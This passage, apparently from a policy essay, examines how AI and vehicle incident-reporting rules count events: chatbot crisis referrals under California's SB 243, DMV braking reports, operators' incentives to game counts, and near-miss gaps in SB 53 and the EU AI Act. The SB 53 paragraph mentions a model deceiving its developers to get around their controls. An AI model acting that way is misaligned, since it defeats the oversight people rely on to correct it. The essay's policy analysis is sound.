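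SB 243 doesn't require operators to report how many users or conversations they have. If it did, readers could separate growth in use from the other causes. Operators already have these figures, so reporting them would take little work. Telling the other causes apart would still require people to review a random sample of conversations.

The total also doesn't show how many people received a referral. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. If each of those replies counted as a notice, one teenager would add as much to the total as 100 people who each saw one. Operators may also count differently. One might record a referral for every message that triggers a notice, and another for every conversation. The number of different users who received a notice would be easier to compare across operators and is closer to what the state needs to know.

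### Incentives to change the count

A vehicle company can report fewer braking events without making its cars safer, either by setting the cars to brake just below the 5 m/s² reporting threshold or by doing more testing on slow roads. The DMV can't detect the first change from the maximum braking rate in each report, because braking below the threshold isn't reported. To detect it, the DMV would also need a sample of braking below the threshold.

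Two members of the public proposed penalties after a set number of accidents or proven close calls, but the DMV refused to tie its decisions to a fixed number of events. A fixed number would have made gaming more tempting, because companies would have known what total to stay under. The DMV can still restrict or suspend a company's permit if it finds an unreasonable risk, so companies still have some reason to keep their numbers low.

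A high number of referrals may look alarming in the press, which gives a chatbot operator a reason to make its classifier less sensitive or to count each conversation only once. But an operator that fails to issue a required notice breaks the law, and CalMatters notes that people injured by a violation can sue. Since an unnecessary notice does an operator almost no harm, many will probably issue more than they need to. The referral count may then rise mainly because operators want to avoid lawsuits, and users who see a hotline number after every sad remark may learn to ignore it.

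### Near misses in AI incident laws

Broader AI laws mostly require reports only after serious harm. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but one resembles a near miss. Developers must report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights. Under that definition, if a chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a medicine, it is a serious incident if the person takes the dose and dies, but not if a pharmacist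 notices the error in time.
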